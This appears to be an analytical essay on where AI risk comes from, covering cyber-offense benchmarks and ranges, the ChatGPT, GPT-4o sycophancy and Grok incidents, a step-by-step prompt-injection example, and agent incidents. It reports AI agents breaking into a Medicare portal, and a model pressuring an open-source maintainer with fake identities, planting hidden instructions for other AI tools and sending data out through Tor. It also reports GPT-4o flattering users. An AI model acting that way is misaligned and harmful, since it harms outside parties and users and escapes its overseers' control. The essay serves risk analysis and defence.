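Evidence from outside Anthropic took longer to appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks. The agency blamed public attack harnesses "combined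 with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorized access to commercial models.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. It still called the result "an uplift in capability", because the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run.

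The timing suggests that the harnesses weren't the only cause. The French activist's campaign used a public harness in the spring, but the NCSC dates the rise to September. Cheap models may have become good enough by then, or more attackers may have learned what was available. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. That comparison covers progress only up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview.

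### Finding flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement started an argument about how much of this depended on the model.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argues that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Fort works at AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws. He divides the work into stages: choosing which code to examine, spotting a flaw, checking that it is real, and repairing it or, for an attacker, turning it into a working attack.

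To test the second stage, he took a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. He isolated the function that contained it, added some context about where its data came from, and gave it to eight smaller or cheaper models, each in a single request without tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

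A subtler showcase flaw, a 27-year-old bug in a related operating system called OpenBSD, produced very different results. One model recovered the full explanation and another recovered part of it, while one of the others classified the code as secure. Size was a poor guide to performance, since the best model used 5.1 billion parameters at a time and outperformed one that used 37 billion. On a third exercise, in which safe code looks dangerous, some small models did better than most of the large ones, although a single short piece of code is weak evidence for ranking them.

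Isolating the function removes much of the work of finding a vulnerability, because a large program can have hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledges that he did not test an unaided search. He argues that a well-designed harness can narrow the search, and that many cheap models looking everywhere will then find more vulnerabilities than a single expensive model that has to guess where to look.

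A critic then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired code. Fort ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed function in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms matter a great deal in a broad search because most code is safe:

share of alarms that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

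Here p is the share of functions that contain a flaw, s is the share of flawed functions that the model flags, and f is the share of safe functions that it flags. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw and the model catches every one. If it also flags two-thirds of the safe functions, as in Fort's test, only one alarm in 667 is real. Even if it flags only 1% of them, it raises ten false alarms for each real flaw.

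The two-thirds rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because a repaired function closely resembles the flawed one and Fort suspects that his prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. Still, a cheap search is useful only if something can separate the real flaws from the false alarms, and Fort takes this as evidence that the surrounding system is essential.

A stronger model can do some of that sorting. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview produces fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can often build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. A developer can therefore reduce false alarms by adding a checking process to the harness or using a more capable model.

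AISLE's work on real software supports Fort's position better than his tests on isolated code do. Its system has found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE had been running the system since mid-2025, so a lot of useful discovery was possible before Mythos Preview. But the total doesn't show how much was due to the system and how much to the models it used, which included Anthropic's.

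Epoch AI looked for a jump in the discovery of serious flaws after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations. At 21 of them, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organizations were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

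Mythos Preview had less impressive results on curl, a data transfer tool that is one of the most heavily checked programs. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those earlier tools. But there may have been little left to find, and Epoch AI considers it unclear how much Mythos Preview improves the discovery of flaws.

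### Turning a flaw into an attack

The evidence is much stronger for a jump in exploitation, which means using a known flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). The trend would have reached that score around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

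Some people concluded from early comparisons that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some of those tests used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

The index combines results from different harnesses, so it can't separate the model's ability from the effect of the software around it. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, comes closer. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser, along with the fix for each. An automatic scorer then checks how much control the model's attack achieves. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model ran in the same harness with up to 300 turns.

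Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model in that harness reached it on any. The only other model on the scoreboard to reach it used a proprietary harness and did so on two flaws. In most bug-fixing results with similar models, by contrast, a better harness could close the gap between models. Cheng and colleagues work with Anthropic, which ran the tests of its own models, but the benchmark's creators verified the results.

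Harness work may be able to add more than the proprietary harness did. Its developers might have done better with more time, and Mythos Preview might also have gained from the harness. But the difference between models was more than ten times as large as what anyone had obtained by changing the harness.

ExploitGym has a broader set of 898 flaws and turns off some standard protections. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview successfully exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, with two hours for each, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models ran in Claude Code, so the harness doesn't explain this tenfold difference either.

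Fort accepts much of this. His small models could reason about how to use the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview used to get around a limit on the size of the attack, though some suggested alternatives that he did not try. He says this kind of inventive engineering is where the stronger model "genuinely separates" from the others, although he thinks tools would narrow the gap.

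OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen material about the older ones during training.

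Changing the model therefore makes a large difference to exploitation, but it is unclear whether the gain comes from new research or more training. Anthropic keeps the details of its own advance private, as the Mythos Preview system card shows. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. Developers can also train related skills directly, as Xiaomi did by including cybersecurity tasks in its reinforcement learning.

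### Attacking a whole network

Most real attacks require many steps on several machines. To test models on such attacks, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

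The operator's budget also made a difference. The models kept getting further as AISI raised the token limit, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the maximum of 100 million tokens. An attacker with more money can therefore get more out of the same weights, even without a better harness.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site that the first version had never solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The improvement probably came from further post-training and, if so, is evidence for the timing claim.

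These networks had weak defenses and a planted route for the attacker. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

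GPT-6.2 Astra was also about 60% cheaper than the older GPT-6 Astra for the same attack. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, much as if someone had already broken in. But the models had no internet access. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures don't show the limit of its ability.

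Even with those reservations, the gap between no successes and a perfect record is hard to attribute to chance. It is also much larger than the gap on short tasks. On the individual challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. On finding and exploiting flaws, they scored 100% and 85%.

Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack, so testing skills separately can miss most of the difference between two models. It can also miss differences in how well the models notice and recover from mistakes.

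The Astra models also did some of the integration themselves. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not previously seen in its ranges. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, people had connected the model to tools that other people had made. Integration remains important, but as models do more of it, an operator needs less engineering skill to assemble a capable attack system.

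### Which stages depend on the model

Together, the attacks and tests suggest different answers for different parts of the work:

| Stage | What success mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Choosing targets and deciding how to use the results | The operator |
| Surveying many targets for familiar weaknesses | The harness and tools, with a competent model |
| Spotting a flaw in a given piece of code | Most models can spot a simple flaw, but a subtle one requires the right model |
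| Separating real flaws from false alarms | Checks in the harness, or a model that can prove the flaw |
| Turning a difficult flaw into an attack | The model |
| Carrying an attack through a well-defended network | The model and the budget for running it |
| Avoiding detection | Unclear |

Avoiding detection is the least certain because AISI's networks had no active defenders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so the gains elsewhere did not extend to evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets. The NCSC finds that current attack harnesses are noisy and easy to detect, but expects this could change if their developers make stealth a priority. The Russian group's automatic rebuilding of malware shows that harness work can help with at least part of avoiding detection.

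The access claim holds up well for the attacks organizations now face most often. The NCSC thinks standard security practices could prevent nearly everything it has seen. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An earlier break-in can also help a later attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by building on another model's progress.

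The claim is weaker for better-defended networks, because the Astra models did compromise one that followed many good practices. But they had unintended initial access, so the test can't show whether they would have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

Attackers also need access to the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although a persistent attacker can try more than once. These safeguards are part of why someone with a cheap open model and a public harness poses a different threat from someone with unrestricted access to a frontier model. The difference will shrink if open models gain the same abilities.

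The novelty claim is largely right for attackers, who have done serious harm by combining methods and tools that others had already made public. The timing claim is harder to judge. It fits the harnesses for those attacks, which people built after the models were on sale. But the largest measured gains in exploitation and network attacks came with new models, and their developers have not disclosed how much of the improvement came from pre-training and how much from post-training.

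## Assistants: risks introduced by tuning, prompts and release

A chatbot can become riskier with little change in its abilities if its maker tunes it differently, rewrites its instructions or offers it to many more people. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have published fairly detailed accounts of three such changes.

### ChatGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and wrote fluently, but it was trained only to continue text. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, it responds to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

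OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with responses and rankings from about 40 contractors. It became the default for developer customers in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had contractors compare models on requests from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned one with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they chose the tuned one 85% of the time.

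A good prompt could provide some of the benefit of tuning. Adding examples of the task to the untuned model's prompt reduced the tuned model's share to 71%. On a log-odds scale, this narrowed the gap between the models from 1.73 to 0.90, or by about half. Tuning closed the whole gap, even for people who didn't know how to write such a prompt.

Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's computing at 10^15 operations per second. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the tuning added 1.6%. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at about 0.3%. OpenAI described the tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since so little extra training could teach it only a limited amount.

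The contractors rated which response they liked, rather than the model's ability. Tuning lowered some scores on standard tests, though OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing some of the original training text back in. But tuning made the model more reliable. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the source, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Tuning also made the model better at following bad instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

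OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT by applying the methods it had used for InstructGPT to a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. The main addition was a set of conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. OpenAI then made ChatGPT available on a free web page. VentureBeat (2022) reported that OpenAI had announced text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model that built on InstructGPT, earlier that week.

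The people who built ChatGPT made modest claims for it in interviews for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. Liam Fedus, another builder, said the conversational data had helped a lot, but that OpenAI hadn't wanted to present the product as a fundamental advance.

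Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary" but "well put together" (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*). He also said that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar models (Popular Science, *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*). LeCun had an obvious reason to play down a rival's success. OpenAI's own staff agreed with him despite having the opposite incentive, which is better evidence.

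ChatGPT gained users much faster than GPT-3. According to Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, GPT-3 had about a million subscribed users after two years, while ChatGPT had a million after five days and 100 million after two months. OpenAI did not expect this growth. Willison (2023) quotes a report that staff ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

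ChatGPT's free web page only partly explains its popularity, because Meta had also offered chatbots and demonstrations to the public. Carpenter recalls that Meta's BlenderBot 3 drew bad press for incoherent and offensive replies. Meta took down the demonstration of Galactica, its model for scientific writing, after three days. These products had different purposes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ChatGPT won its audience partly because OpenAI had tuned it well enough for people to keep using it.

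Some users soon got ChatGPT to produce malware that stole credit card numbers. Its tendency to make things up, which had been OpenAI's biggest concern before the release, now affected millions of people. OpenAI kept the product online and updated it several times. One way it did this was by having a second chatbot attack ChatGPT and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

Heaven reports that before ChatGPT's launch, the team tried to break the model and gave outside groups and trusted users early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said they found some unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. Since GPT-3.5 was already available, they didn't consider ChatGPT a completely new risk. The comparison between the two models was reasonable, but it left out the size of the audience. Agarwal later said that ChatGPT's popularity had made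 problems they already knew about critical.

An inspector who examined GPT-3.5 at the end of its training run could have found most of ChatGPT's ability and many of its faults. Someone who read the InstructGPT paper in March 2022 would have learned how to make such a model easy to use, and that it would usually follow harmful instructions too. Neither would have learned how many people would soon use ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff had all of this information and still underestimated the number of users by a factor of ten or more.

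### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since adding the model to ChatGPT almost a year earlier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involves new post-training. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and test the result.

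The update of April 25 combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users click. What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal gets:

reward = (weight of main signal × main score) + (weight of user feedback × feedback score)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the user signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. Changing only the weights therefore teaches the model to flatter, although nobody asked it to.

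OpenAI thinks the changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated GPT-4o complimented users, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate dizziness and hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

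The update had been through several kinds of test:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, not flattery |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off |

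OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' concerns against the favorable numbers. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

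The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. OpenAI says this removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was therefore in use for four or five days.

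A check on GPT-4o's original training run couldn't have found the fault, because it didn't exist until about a year later. A rule that also covered post-training would have applied to the faulty model, but an inspector using OpenAI's tests would probably have passed it, as OpenAI did, because none of those tests checked for the particular tendency involved.

Published research could have suggested that test. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it blamed some of the model's long-windedness on trainers who preferred longer answers, and on the "well-known" problem of training too hard on an imperfect score. Ouyang and colleagues had warned that what a business customer wants, such as more time spent on its platform, might not be good for the people using it. A careful reader would have known what to look for in any model trained on approval, but not that this update had gone wrong.

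### Grok's extremist posts

Grok is xAI's chatbot. It also has an account on the social network X, where people can tag it in a post and get a public reply. A system prompt sets how it behaves there. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes two earlier incidents caused by changes to that prompt. In February 2025 an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May someone made an unauthorized change, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review.

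Two further changes came in July. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI edited Grok's public prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. An earlier version had only included a warning against automatically deferring to the media.

The second change was an accident, according to xAI. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the software that feeds the model added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI later ran experiments to see which lines mattered and blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Together they led Grok to match whatever it found in a thread,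 including hate speech.

Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok gave some of these replies without being prompted in that direction. According to Maginative, Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted the country's president, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

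xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and switched off Grok's account at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. It deleted the added instructions, reworked the software and replayed the threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem was gone.

xAI attributes none of the fault to the model and says, as evidence, that no other service using a Grok model was affected. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a New York Times test that also shows how much instructions alone can change a model's answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the various prompts that xAI had used over time. By July 11, changes to the prompt had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version without those prompts gave much more neutral answers. The test covered ordinary political slant, though, and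 not the conditions that produced praise for Hitler.

Musk later put some of the blame on the model. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* also credits the independent tester Wyatt Walls with a theory that xAI had quietly put its next model, Grok 4, on X before the official launch. The evidence is thin. Walls noticed that Grok had answered a question as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's posts when people asked for its opinion.

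Even if xAI didn't secretly change the model, its explanation seems incomplete. The instructions to sound human and match a thread's tone contained no praise for Hitler, so the praise must have come from the thread, the model's training or both. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that Grok had trained partly on X posts. As in the harness experiments, the effect seems to have come from the combination of model and software. The instructions explain why the posts started that night, but a different model given the same instructions might not have written them.

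A week later, the incident caused a smaller one. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it doesn't have, the model searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its fix, which was to adjust the prompt. The search tool supplied the bad content, and the earlier posts had added to what it could find.

A check on a training run probably could not have prevented the July posts. xAI says it tests each new model alone, then again with the prompt and tools it will use on X. Only the second kind of test could have caught added instructions, and only if xAI had run it after the software update. xAI has not said whether it did. Published research gave no warning either, because nobody had used a new method. The public prompt gave a little warning, and The Verge reported its "politically incorrect" line on July 7. But the lines xAI blamed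 came in through its software, so a reader of the public prompt would probably not have seen them.

### Is this capability at all?

An objector could fairly say that these cases have nothing to do with the timing claim, which is about capability. GPT-4o and Grok didn't gain any new abilities, and ChatGPT's builders say it was hardly more capable than the models before it. The problem was how the models behaved, and it mattered because of the number of people involved, which sounds much more like the access claim.

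The first half of this objection is right for GPT-4o and Grok. Flattery and extremism are tendencies, and nothing suggests that either model became better at anything dangerous. The objection applies less clearly to ChatGPT. A skilled developer could already get most of the same results from GPT-3.5, but someone who had never written a prompt could not, so tuning and a chat window gave that person new ability in practice. Most of the underlying skill still came from pre-training, so ChatGPT only weakly supports the timing claim.

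The access claim fits ChatGPT well if reach counts as a kind of access, and it reasonably can, since Sharkey's "affordances" include any opportunity a system has to affect the world. It fits the other two cases less well. GPT-4o had roughly the same audience and permissions before the April update as after it, and Grok could already post on X before July 7. Access can't explain why the trouble began in either case. It helps explain how much harm the trouble could do, which a simple formula makes clearer:

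people harmed = users × share in a risky situation × rise in bad answers × chance that a bad answer does harm

Suppose one user in 10,000 is in a situation where flattery could hurt them, an update raises the share of bad answers in such situations by 10 percentage points, and one bad answer in ten does real harm. The update would then harm 500 people if the assistant had 500 million users, but only one if it had a million. These rates are guesses, but they show why a small trial could look reassuring. Among 100,000 trial users, only ten would be in a risky situation, and the update would produce about one extra bad answer, while thousands of other users might be clicking thumbs-up.

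Wide reach also meant that users reported both faults within days, and both companies could undo the damage quickly because they ran the service themselves. But ChatGPT's reach also led to a rush of investment that no rollback could reverse. Heaven calls it a gold rush, and Carpenter mentions a reported $10 billion from Microsoft. A product made with mostly old methods thus helped pay for new research and larger training runs.

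The distinction between conduct and capability matters less for regulation than for the argument about where capability comes from. In all three cases, something important changed after the large training run, and an inspection at the end of that run would have missed it. This claim about risk can be true even if the timing claim is false.

These cases don't show how often such faults occur. They are well documented because they embarrassed large companies in public, and the explanations come mostly from the companies themselves. Some of GPT-4o's other updates may have been harmless, or may have had faults too slight for users to notice. A list of public cases would also omit any dangerous ability that a developer found and fixed during training. An accurate count would require companies to report the faults that outsiders don't see.

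## Agents: risks introduced by access and permissions

A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent's harness runs whatever the model writes as a tool call, so a mistake can have consequences before anyone reads it. How bad those consequences are depends largely on what the agent can access.

### How an answer becomes an act

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's email. A stranger has sent a message with a line in white text on a white background, telling the reader to find the latest bank statement and forward it to a certain address. If the user pastes that message into an ordinary chatbot, the worst likely result is an odd summary. An agent with access to the mailbox can do much more:

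1. The harness logs in with the user's credentials and copies the new messages into the model's context.
2. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's line as parts of one text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but the training doesn't always work.
3. If the model follows the stranger's line, it writes a tool call to search for the statement, and the harness searches years of private mail.
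4. The model writes another tool call, and the harness sends the statement from the user's own account.

An attacker can steal private data through an agent by planting instructions in content the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. This kind of theft requires the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Each of the three is ordinary and useful by itself, but the programmer Simon Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta".

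If the agent loses permission to send email and can only write drafts for the user to send, the same model still follows the planted line just as often. It finds the bank statement and addresses a draft to the stranger, but the statement stays in the mailbox unless the user sends the draft.

A better model would also help, though less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model follows one planted line in 100 and an attacker sends 100 of them:

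chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a new model follows only one in 1,000, the chance falls to about 10%. Without permission to send, it falls to zero, provided that the user checks drafts and the agent has no other way to get data out. Even "read-only" web access breaks the second condition, because an agent that can open web pages can request an address on the attacker's server with the stolen text written into it.

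The drawback is that an assistant that can't send email is less useful, and many people would rather have the useful one.

### OpenClaw

The popularity of OpenClaw showed how much access people were willing to give agents. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, published this open-source agent in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It spread quickly in late January 2026, when he renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic objected that the old name was too close to Claude, and then OpenClaw a few days later. In February he joined OpenAI and said a foundation would take over the project.

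Steinberger built OpenClaw without training a model for it. It is a harness that runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and passes them to a model of the user's choice, often one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It keeps notes in files from one conversation to the next and can start work on a schedule. Users connected it to their email, calendars, files and browsers, and let it run commands. This gave it all three parts of Willison's trifecta, plus the ability to run almost any program.

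OpenClaw used familiar components, and people were already using the same models in chat windows. It added a convenient way to give a model broad, lasting access to someone's digital life. It therefore fits both the novelty claim and the access claim well.

One documented security failure was in the agent's control page, not the model. In versions released before the end of January, the page accepted a server address from a web link and sent that server the user's access token without asking. If a user clicked a malicious link, the attacker could take control of the agent and turn off its sandbox and its requests for approval. This was an ordinary web security mistake, but it was unusually serious because the agent could do so much.

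Another problem came from "skills", add-ons that contained instructions and code and that anyone could publish. Security researchers at Cisco tested one and found that it used prompt injection and silently sent data to an outside server. A user who installed such a skill gave untrusted content to an agent that already had access to private data and an outside connection.

It can also be hard to know how much access an agent has. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and taking some measures to conceal the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Whoever sets an agent's permissions can easily overlook information like this left in the system.

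### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenClaw's users chose to risk their own data, but in June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into someone else's computer.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

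The model had no password for the portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had sent commands through the portal's public interface for requesting statistics, and the server had run them. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access.

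| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | Staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
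| September 15 | Services Australia confirmed that the flaw was real |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies learned of the breach |

The government thus received its first notice 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, OpenAI apologized and said its models had accessed government websites without authorization "during internal training and evaluation". It named four agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) covered the October 6 hearing at which Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered to Australian lawmakers.

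Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites might not have prevented this attack. An agent researching Australian medical spending has a good reason to visit a public portal of Medicare statistics, so the list could well have included it. The attack also went through the same interface as a legitimate query, and OpenAI would have had to check what the agent was sending, as well as where, to stop it.

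The model's ability mattered too. The agent had an open connection to the health institute's website but got nothing private from it. At the Medicare portal it found a flaw, where a less capable model might have retrieved only the public figures. This is consistent with the earlier point that ability and access multiply each other. The agent was still in training or testing, which also shows that an agent can do harm outside the company before it becomes a product.

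### AISI's test on the open internet

About five weeks later, something similar happened during one of AISI's own tests, according to its *Incident Report*. In this hacking test, agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times, using seven models. It left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous use.

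In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. The worst came from Claude Mythos 5, which tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the code. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

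AISI partly blames its own set-up. A mistake in some of the prompts made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the runs were not monitored in real time. Mythos 5 still behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

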